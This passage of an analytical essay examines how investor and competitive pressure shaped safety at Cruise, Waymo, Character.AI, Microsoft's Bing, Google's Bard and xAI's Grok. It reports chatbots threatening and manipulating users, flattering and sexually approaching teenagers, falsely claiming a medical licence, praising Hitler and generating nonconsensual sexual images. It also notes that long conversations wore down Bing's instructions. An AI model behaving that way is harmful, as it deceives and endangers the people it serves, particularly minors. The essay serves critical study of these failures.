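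The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) warns against relying too much on the lawyers' report, because their clients included GM and they quote Cruise's internal discussions at length but say nothing about GM's. The report is therefore not evidence either way on whether GM, Cruise's owner, was pressing the company to keep its taxis running.

Cruise's written reports were a more serious matter than the briefings. In November 2024 the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission does not contradict the law firm's finding, which concerned what Cruise said in the meetings. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and in return prosecutors put the charge on hold for three years, according to Claims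 Journal (2024). NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for reports that left out the dragging. Cruise also settled with California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, for $112,500.

Those fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum beside the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not fully disclosed what happened, and Cruise soon took its cars off the road across the country. In November it recalled all 950 of them to change how the software behaved after a collision. For the three weeks before the suspension, passengers and pedestrians had shared the streets with cars that might have dragged someone else, while regulators who could have stopped them lacked the full facts. Secrecy played no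 part in the decision to launch the cars, but it delayed the reversal of that decision, as critics say secrecy does.

### Why fast expansion made silence tempting

Cruise had enough money in 2023 but was spending it very quickly. GM lost about $700 million on the company in that year's third quarter. GM had told its shareholders that Cruise could bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, which would require a much larger fleet. In August, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was preparing to open in several more cities.

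Most of a robotaxi company's costs, such as engineers, maps and software, stay much the same whether it runs 100 cars or 10,000. Each extra car helps to cover them, which gives managers a reason to expand before the software is quite ready. Expansion also gives a company more to lose from reporting an accident honestly. An official in Houston or Miami who reads about a bad accident in San Francisco may decide to wait, which matters more to a company about to open in ten cities than to one that operates in a single city. California had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet in August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

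But the same calculation makes concealment more dangerous, because a company can lose access to every city at once over one lie. Silence would have helped Cruise only if it could expect nobody to find out, and people who could share the video already had it. The written report looks like a bad gamble by managers who were thinking about next week's headlines. How much GM's targets contributed is a guess, since no investigation has published what GM said to Cruise.

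In December 2024, less than a month after the settlement with prosecutors, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM had kept funding them long after Cruise lost its permit, and for 14 months after the woman in San Francisco was injured. It kept the engineers to work on driver assistance in its ordinary cars.

### Waymo, which also had investors

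Waymo received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Cruise. It started in 2009 as a Google project and took eleven years to open a driverless service to the general public, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Its parent company, Alphabet, had enough money to wait. Waymo has also raised a lot of outside money, some of it from venture firms, including a $5.6 billion round in 2024 and a $16 billion round in February 2026 that valued it at $126 billion.

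Waymo has published data on its crashes since 2020. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a driver, Waymo's own researchers reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison depends on estimating how many minor crashes human drivers never report. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths, because there are about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in the US, and human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the study's distance. Outsiders can still check the method and dispute it, which they couldn't do with Uber's mileage figures in 2017.

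Waymo has had safety problems. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the NTSB opened an investigation the following month. Also in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says it contacted NHTSA the same day.

Waymo makes it hard to argue that outside money leads to unsafe releases. All three companies spent enormous sums that did not come from fares, and Waymo, which has raised the most, has the best safety record. The conditions attached to the money may matter more. Uber's engineers believed their unit might close unless it soon impressed the company's chief executive, and Cruise had a revenue target two years away. For most of its history, Waymo had an owner that would keep funding it whether or not it expanded to another city.

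Waymo was usually ahead, which could also explain its caution, and three companies are too few to rule this out. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a clear leader can take its time. Uber was far behind, and Cruise was close enough to Waymo in 2023 to have a reason to hurry. Waymo had both patient investors and a long lead, so we can't tell from its record which of them kept it careful.

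Waymo, which once expanded slowly, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week by early 2026 and planning to open in more than a dozen new cities. Investors had just put $16 billion into the company to share in that growth. Waymo now faces many of the temptations that Cruise faced, with far more cars on the road.

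## Character.AI: from venture funding to bankruptcy

Two Google researchers founded Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, in November 2021. Ten months later it offered its product to anyone aged 13 or over, whereas Waymo took eleven years to open a driverless service to the general public. By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt. Its court papers, the lawsuits against it and a blog post by its main investor give a picture of its money and motives that is unusually detailed for a private company.

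### Why the founders left Google

At Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena. Shazeer had co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. In a memo titled "Meena Eats the World", he predicted that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. Google's executives declined to release it, citing concerns about safety and fairness, and both men left in 2021. This account comes from a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, which the blogger paserbyp (2024) reposted. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of an earlier Journal report, also says they quit after managers stalled the release.

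Shazeer gave much the same reason in public. Futurism quotes him telling TIME in 2023 that he wanted to get the technology to billions of users and had chosen a start-up because it "can move faster". On a podcast that year he described the plan as "let's get it into users' hands, and see what happens". He was talking about what people would use the chatbots for, but the plan also left the public to find out what could go wrong.

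Character.AI's founders were impatient with an employer that had told them to wait. Neither investors nor rivals seem to have forced the early release, since the service opened in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT and six months before the company's largest funding round.

It is harder to establish how specific Google's worries were. According to Futurism, the company thought that Meena needed more testing and that its risks to the public were unclear. Gondola reposts a 60 Minutes caption in which a former Google employee says of the harm to teenagers, "This is the harm we were trying to prevent." The employee spoke after the deaths, so the remark is weaker evidence than a written warning from 2021 would be.

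### Conversation as the product

A user makes a character by giving it a name, description, voice and greeting, and can then publish it for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. A language model writes what the character might say next, based on the description and the conversation so far. The company didn't have to write the characters itself, and users created 2.7 million of them in the five months to March 2023.

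Character.AI's users came for the conversation itself, whereas someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a question can leave once they have the answer. Futurism describes characters that ask about the user's life, comment on their appearance, confide "secrets" and rarely disagree. On Reddit, users complained that characters made unprompted romantic advances and continued after being told no. One wrote that this happened while they were having a mental breakdown.

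The founders told Bloomberg (*Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal*, 2024) that they wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence. They had not planned a romance service, but the Journal reported that staff increasingly had to try to stop customers from romantic role-play.

In March 2023 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Character.AI's main investor, led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, although it had no revenue at the time, according to NBC Chicago. Sarah Wang, the partner who joined the board, explained the decision in the blog post *Investing in Character.AI* (Wang, 2023). She argued that the hard part was conversation that "holds onto your attention". She reported that users spent an average of two hours a day on the site and that the company fed their chats back into its model, so more conversation would improve the characters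 and attract still more conversation. She listed "romantic relationships" among the possible uses of AI companionship.

Long conversations were useful to Character.AI mainly as training data and as evidence of demand to show investors. They did much less for its cash. The company eventually charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls, so subscribers who talked for longer increased its computing costs without paying more. Long conversations became more profitable in mid-2025, when Character.AI began selling advertising, which brings in more money the longer users stay.

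Wang did not say how the company used the chats in training. If it favoured replies that kept people talking, the model would have become better at flattery and flirtation even if nobody wanted that, because the data would look the same whether a user was happy or was lonely and unable to stop typing. Crichton's swarm goes wrong in the same way, because conditions in the desert favour particles that multiply, while Xymos only wanted them to cope with wind.

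### Google's $2.7 billion

Executives were discussing another funding round within four months of the first, according to The Information, and Bloomberg reports early talks at a $5 billion valuation. Google considered investing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, according to NDTV's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Rehire AI Genius To Co-Lead Gemini*. No round at the $5 billion valuation followed. By 2024 much larger companies had popular chatbots, including Google with Bard. Character.AI was struggling to cover its costs, and Shazeer was sounding out buyers.

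In August 2024 Google paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion. The payment was officially for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but the Journal reported that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason. Shazeer and De Freitas returned with about 30 colleagues, and Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares. Large technology companies had made several such deals that year, because hiring a start-up's researchers and licensing its technology doesn't need the regulatory approval that a takeover does.

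Part of Google's payment bought out the investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Those who had invested at $1 billion got back about 2.5 times their money in under 18 months, though the company had never made a profit. The remaining employees became its owners, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Without its leading researchers, Character.AI stopped building its own models and adapted free ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. In Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, the new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, says the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations and now sees itself as an entertainment business.

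### The rules for children

Character.AI marketed itself as safe for users aged 13 and over. Futurism, The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) together show how the rules changed.

| Date | Rules for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Minimum age of 13; terms of use that forbid some graphic content |
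| By August 2025 | A separate model for under-18s; warnings about excessive use |
| 29 October 2025 | Temporary restrictions on open-ended chat, including a limit of two hours a day |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for ending open-ended chat |

Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes the two-hour limit. The limit matched the average daily use that Wang had celebrated in 2023, so it would have restrained only the heaviest users.

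The company knew early on that many of its users were young. Futurism cites a report by The Information that Character.AI's leaders blamed a sharp fall in traffic in autumn 2023 on the start of the school year. The company repeatedly refused to tell journalists what share of its users were minors. After the first lawsuit, Futurism's reporters found characters open to minors that acted as paedophiles grooming the user. The company's own moderators could have found these characters at least as easily.

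When the company announced the ban, it cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to Futurism. It did not mention the lawsuits. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, links the decision to both legal and regulatory pressure. The regulators were right to ask, because a filter can remove a sexual message but can't make a child less attached to a character who is always available and always agrees. If that attachment is the danger, only a limit on the product would address it, and that limit came more than three years after launch.

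Character.AI's history challenges the argument that early release exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. As the argument predicts, users found and reported the unwanted advances. Staff also knew about the role-play before the founders left, but the company took years to act.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI's chatbots extensively. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleges that characters drew him into romantic and sexual conversations, that he became obsessed with them, and that his mental health collapsed over ten months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*, the complaint alleges that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones*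 character. It also alleges that the company neither alerted a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

Garcia's broader claim is that Character.AI and Google tried out an untested product on the public, including children, while knowing that it was probably dangerous. In the complaint, her lawyers call the start-up a "vehicle" for technology that Google would eventually control. The founders' statements support the first part of the claim, since Shazeer said openly that he would release the product and see what happened. Google's refusal to release Meena is less direct evidence than it seems, because Character.AI trained a new model from scratch, and Google's judgement of Meena doesn't show how well its makers tested their next chatbot.

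The idea that Character.AI was a vehicle for Google is weaker still. Google considered investing in 2023 and paid $2.7 billion a year later, which looks more like regret over its earlier caution than a plan. Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who helped bring Shazeer back, has said the company used to be too timid about releasing AI products.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". The judge refused in May 2025. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company then asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive what AI applications produce.

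This defence has merit. American courts have been reluctant to make publishers and film studios pay when someone dies after reading a book or watching a film, and a looser rule would threaten novelists as well as chatbot companies. Unlike a novel, however, a chatbot can be designed to detect when a 14-year-old user mentions suicide. Much of Garcia's case concerns missing safeguards, such as an alert to a parent, which a company could add without censoring any story.

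The judge's refusal was not a finding against Character.AI, because at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits in states that included Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. These cases ended before any court had decided whether a chatbot contributed to a child's death, or whether the company had tested its product adequately. Lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT raise similar questions.

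Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual conduct. Like Garcia, the state would have to connect conversations to injuries, and a defendant can point to other causes in a troubled child's life.

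Pennsylvania brought an easier case in May, alleging that one chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave a false licence number. The state relies on a law against practising medicine without a licence, which lets a court stop the practice without proof that it injured anyone. The case therefore avoids the question of what caused a death, and anyone can check the licence number against state records. But it offers much less protection, because a chatbot can give terrible advice without claiming any qualifications.

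### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 gives a company court protection from its creditors while it reorganises or sells itself. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent, according to *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, a Reuters report of the first hearing published by CNA. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

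Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, citing Reuters, gives revenue and computing costs for the first eight months of 2026. Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), a Polish summary of the court papers, adds the cost of pay and benefits. The monthly averages are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| 2026 | $ million a month |
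|---|---|
| Revenue in August, the best month | 5.3 |
| Computing, January to August | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits, January to August | 2.5 |
| Loss before the bankruptcy | 8 to 9 |

Computing and pay cost about $9.5 million a month, while revenue in the best month, August, was $5.3 million. Character.AI would therefore have lost money even without the lawsuits. The reported loss implies $4 million to $5 million a month in other costs, including legal fees. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million of the August revenue, which at $9.99 each is about 280,000 subscribers, or one user in 43. Advertising brought in the other $2.5 million.

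Spider's Web reports that Colin Adams, the chief executive at the time of the filing, told the court that the company had struggled to make a profit from the start. But its finances were improving. Its monthly spending on computing fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025, and its revenue had roughly doubled since July 2025. The company earned more after it banned teenagers from open-ended chat than before, which makes it hard to blame the ban for the collapse. Monthly users may have fallen after the ban, from 20 million in February 2025 to the 12 million in the court papers, though the Los Angeles Times still gave a figure above 20 million in October 2026.

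The company could not find anyone to fund the years it still needed. According to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*, it approached 28 possible partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable. The lawsuits and investigations probably hurt the search for funding more than the monthly accounts, because few investors want to buy part of a company that American states are suing and regulators in the UK, Italy, Russia and Australia are investigating. By late summer, managers feared that too few employees would stay to keep the company running.

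Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the app and the business at an auction in early December. It bid $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million including other items, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology. A judge must still approve both sales, and the hearing begins on 7 December.

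### How much the investors explain

When Andreessen Horowitz led the funding round in March 2023, Character.AI already had its characters, a minimum age of 13, and users who spent two hours a day on the product. The firm did not invent the product or order its release. The design also changed little after the investors left. A year after the buyout, Anand put average use at 80 minutes a day, and the figure in the 2026 court papers was two hours.

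Wang's post is still the clearest statement in any of these cases of what an investor hoped to get. She praised the feature that later worried parents and regulators, and a board that includes an investor with these hopes is unlikely to ask why users can't stop using the product. But a post announcing an investment is partly an advertisement. It doesn't record what Wang said in board meetings, and it was the staff under the founders who had to deal with the romantic role-play.

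The investors' largest contribution was probably money. If the company had needed to cover its costs from subscriptions, it would have limited or ended free use, and fewer teenagers would have spent their evenings there. Venture capital, and then Google's payment, let it keep the product free for millions of people while losing money on the average user. The investors' role therefore explains the scale of the harm better than it explains the design, which came from two engineers who wanted to move faster than Google would let them.

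### Who gained and who paid

Character.AI's early investors made a profit because they sold in August 2024, two months before Garcia filed her lawsuit. They had already taken their profits out, so they did not need limited liability. Broughman and Wansley's account of venture capital, in which a few huge successes pay for many failures, would suggest that investors lose their money when a company like this fails.

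Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Disney, which had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters in September 2025, hired Anand as its chief technology officer ten days before the bankruptcy filing. It then offered jobs to 66 Character.AI employees and has budgeted $60 million a year for them, or about $900,000 each.

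The shares that employees took over in 2024 are probably worthless. The company's asset sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of its debts, so some creditors may go unpaid. The families who sued were fortunate that Google was also a defendant and joined the settlements, because people who sue a company that can't pay usually have no one else to recover money from. If the founders had gone to a poorer employer, or to none, the families might be waiting for payment with the other creditors.

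The bankruptcy may also harm users, because the court is selling their conversations with the characters, which Wang saw as the source of the company's value. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that the assets for sale include account details, the content of chats and training data. A coalition of states objected on 20 November. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the states say that some users disclosed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders in their chats, and that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or requests to delete data after the sale.

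The company replies that the buyer will run the service rather than trade in data, and that it will not transfer any account belonging to someone under 18. It can keep the second promise only if it knows which users are under 18. The court papers list more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered with an age below 18. A 13-year-old who entered an adult's birth year is among the other 19 million, unless the company's later age checks identified the user as a minor.

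## Bing, Bard and Grok: launches by companies that were behind

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot, Meena. In March 2023 Google released a chatbot called Bard, six weeks after Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Neither company needed investors' money. Microsoft had made a profit of about $73 billion in its latest financial year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, about $60 billion. If they hurried, it was because of competition with each other and with OpenAI. The case of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, is harder to interpret, because it was trying to catch up with rivals while raising billions of dollars.

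The three companies were behind in different ways. Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's best model, but Bing handled only about 3% of the world's searches. Google dominated search and had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but it had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. xAI was new, and its models were weaker than its competitors'.

### What Microsoft had seen before it launched Bing's chatbot

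Microsoft opened the new Bing to its first users on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." A Microsoft finance executive told investors that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Because Bing's share was so small, Microsoft could gain a lot from a bold launch while risking few search customers. Its position was much like that of a nearly worthless company, for which a gamble makes sense.

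Bing's chatbot behaved strangely within days of its launch. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

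Microsoft had come across similar behavior before the launch. It had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was rude and had said that reporting it was useless. Microsoft said that those tests used earlier models, so the complaint doesn't prove that anyone knew how the new version would behave, but it was a good reason to test long and hostile conversations before the launch. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing its unreleased model, GPT-4, into Bing without more training.

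A year later Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who led *AI 2027*, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version before the board reviewed them.

Chatbots base each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long argument gradually outweighs the chatbot's original instructions. Microsoft found that after 15 or more questions Bing could become confused or copy the tone of the person asking. Its fix was a simple limit, introduced on 17 February, of five questions per conversation and 50 a day, which it raised over the following months. Only about 1% of conversations had run past 50 messages, so the limit made little difference to most users.

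Bing is therefore the strongest of these cases for early release. Users found the fault while it was still mostly embarrassing, and Microsoft fixed it in ten days. But Microsoft could have found it just as easily by asking a few dozen employees to talk to the chatbot for two hours each. The launch gave Microsoft a head start over Google and left some of the testing to the public.

### Bard and the reviewers who said it was not ready

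Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. Its advertisement for Bard included a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion on 8 February. The fall was a kind of shareholder pressure, although Google wasn't asking shareholders for anything. It gave Google reason both to be more careful and to move faster, since investors were reacting to a careless mistake and to the fear that Google was late.

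Google released Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that some employees had criticised Bard before its release. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in a message group viewed by nearly 7,000 colleagues that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. According to Bloomberg, a review team then submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready, and the team's manager, Jen Gennai, overruled it.

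Gennai replied that she had not made the decision alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google added that responsible AI remained a top priority. In both her account and Bloomberg's, the reviewers advised against release and their superiors went ahead anyway. The accounts differ on whether Google weighed that advice properly, which an outsider can't judge without seeing the evaluation.

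No one has traced a serious injury to Bard. The case matters because two years earlier Google's doubts had led it to hold back Meena. The models had improved by 2023, which explains part of the change, but the larger difference was that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users and Microsoft was using the same technology to compete with Google's main business. This is fairly strong evidence that a rival can change a cautious company's decision even when no investor asks for the change.

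### Grok praises Hitler

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that Musk also owns, and anyone there can ask it a question in public. Everyone reading the thread can see a bad reply, whereas only the user saw one from Bing's chatbot.

On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler, linking Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, took the account's text replies offline for a time and apologised on 12 July. It blamed outdated code that had added old instructions to the account for 16 hours. These included a line saying that Grok was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and others directing it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, so it imitated the extremist posts in threads it joined.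 Two days before the posts, xAI had also added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

An afternoon of testing the new instructions on a few hundred hateful posts would probably have exposed the problem. Companies rarely publish the sentences that caused a failure, and xAI deserves some credit for doing so. It was less careful with its next, more powerful model, Grok 4. It launched the model on 9 July, the day after the posts, and did not publish a system card, the usual report of safety test results, until August.

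### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, X gave users a button for editing any picture on the network with Grok. Thousands of people used it to remove the clothing from photographs of women. DevStyler puts the total at more than one million sexualised images, including deepfakes of real women and minors. The *New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

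These figures come from samples and automatic classification, and the campaign group's definition included people in swimwear. They also can't show how many of the people pictured had consented. Even if only one image in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, there would be hundreds of thousands of such images.

People outside the company could have foreseen this abuse, because people had used "nudify" apps on schoolgirls for years and other large developers already blocked such requests. According to Reuters, Musk responded with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. On 9 January X restricted image requests to paying subscribers, who could still make abusive images. Five days later, about two weeks into the outcry, it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

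Regulators responded unusually quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California and the European Commission opened their own that month. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* reports that officials in several Asian countries, the US, the UK and the EU had called for tougher action or a temporary ban. The new limits have not fully worked. In June 2026 WIRED found Grok still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

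People who were harmed may have trouble suing. In a case in San Jose over the deepfakes, xAI points out that three X users clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms, according to KQED. Since November 2024, those terms have required disputes to go to courts in northern Texas, although X is not headquartered there. Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls this a form of "judge shopping".

### "Everyone's job is safety"

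By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, five of them within a year, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said that the company had reorganised to work faster and had let some people go. Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation. One, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, called safety "a dead org at xAI". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, they also said that staff were unhappy with the focus on sexual content and that Musk deliberately made the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

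Anonymous former employees may exaggerate, and "zero" is an exaggeration. xAI once had a safety team, and Norman Mu, who led it, listed the company's first risk management framework and first model cards among its work in his farewell message. But the heads of product safety and model behaviour also left, and former staff described engineers putting changes straight into the live product with little review.

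Musk replied that there was no separate department because "everyone's job is safety". He called such departments fake, with no power except to calm outsiders, and CryptoRank reports that he cited Tesla and SpaceX as proof that a company doesn't need one. He is partly right, since Google's reviewers had a department and their managers still overruled them. But Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division, and accident investigators counted that among its failings.

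The comparison with cars and rockets is also weak because engineers learn quickly when a rocket explodes, and government agencies test cars and license launches. When someone uses Grok to make a fake nude image of a classmate, no equipment fails at xAI to alert its engineers. SpaceX's safety record is also poorer than Musk implies, since Reuters reported in 2023 that it had documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries there. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively.

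### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and later worked on its safety team. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, in the Superior Court in Santa Clara County, California. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives only his side.

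Kim says that from December 2024 he warned his superiors that xAI gave too little attention to safety, and that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed testing the model more strongly and training it to refuse dangerous questions. In mid-2025 he began studying political and racial bias in Grok with Dan Hendrycks, the company's outside safety adviser. He concluded that the model treated some racial groups worse than others because of how xAI had trained it, and in August he sent a report to the legal department.

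Kim blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who was his supervisor and who, according to Fortune, led the company's research and safety work. Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless", said that "AI will kill us all anyway", and wanted to reach superintelligence first at any cost. His most specific allegation concerns Grok Code 1, a programming model that xAI released in August 2025. Kim alleges that Ba misdescribed the model to avoid tests that European law required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, until Musk intervened.

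On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Musk on the bias project. The following Monday, days before Kim was due to present the project to the company's leaders, Ba told him that it was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Most of the safety team left afterwards, according to Kim, and Musk never answered Kim's message asking for his job back.

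Some of Kim's account needs caution. Apart from Ba, the only witness he names to the dismissal is Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. That non-profit made Kim its president the week before he sued. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity would hurt most. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, which would be an ordinary pay dispute. None of this makes his account false, and xAI could have had more than one motive for firing him.

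Kim's explanation of the Hitler posts is closer to xAI's than he suggests. He dismisses the company's claim that bad code was responsible and blames clumsy instructions, written to counter a supposed bias and further Musk's aim of making the model reject anything "woke". But the code that xAI blamed consisted of instructions, so he and the company disagree mainly about why someone wrote them. Kim also says that Ba resisted guardrails for Grok 4. The posts appeared the day before Grok 4 launched, so those guardrails could have prevented them only if the model was already answering on X.

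Kim can win without proving that Grok was dangerous. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If he shows that his reports contributed to his dismissal, xAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. A verdict would therefore be better evidence of how xAI treats critics than of how safe its models are.

Neither company had commented when Claims Journal published the Reuters report *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) discussed the case alongside the earlier uproar over Grok's pictures. By early December, no ruling, settlement or trial date had been reported. xAI has meanwhile changed its name twice, first to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following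 Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk announced the second change in October.

### Why Grok's safeguards were so weak

The need for investors' money is the weakest explanation for Grok's unsafe releases. xAI did need money. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that it was spending about $1 billion more than it earned each month, though Musk denied this. But xAI had raised $10 billion in debt and equity a week before the Hitler posts, and it announced another $20 billion in January 2026 while the deepfakes were spreading. The scandals evidently did not keep investors away, and there is no sign that investors asked for the features involved. Two former OpenAI employees and several non-profits later tried to use investors to restrain the company. In a letter that Encode describes, they warned prospective buyers of SpaceX shares that xAI's safety record carried "unpriced risks".

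The need to catch up is a more convincing explanation. Kim says xAI was trying to overtake its competitors when he joined, and a former employee told The Verge that the company was still "stuck in the catch-up phase" two years later. This fits the thin testing, the launch of Grok 4 a day after a scandal and, if Kim is right, Ba's preference for an unsafe model over a poor one. It also fits the race experiment, in which players who fell behind took somewhat more risks, though the evidence for that is weak.

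Being behind does little to explain which safeguards Grok lacked. In a race model, a team drops precautions because they slow it down, but having a chatbot refuse to undress strangers in photos does not slow research. Microsoft and Google were also behind, and Microsoft tightened its chatbot's restrictions within ten days of launch. A company with a weaker model might still attract customers by offering what its rivals refuse to, and it would then be trying to catch up by increasing engagement.

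There is good evidence for that search as well. The faulty instructions explicitly told Grok to be engaging. A week after the Hitler posts, xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious animated companion for paying users. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that Musk had pressed staff to increase the number of seconds people spent with Grok. X profits from attention, as Character.AI did once it sold advertising. But Character.AI wanted long conversations at least as much, and it made weak attempts to stop them from turning sexual, so a wish for engagement doesn't by itself make a company remove the filters.

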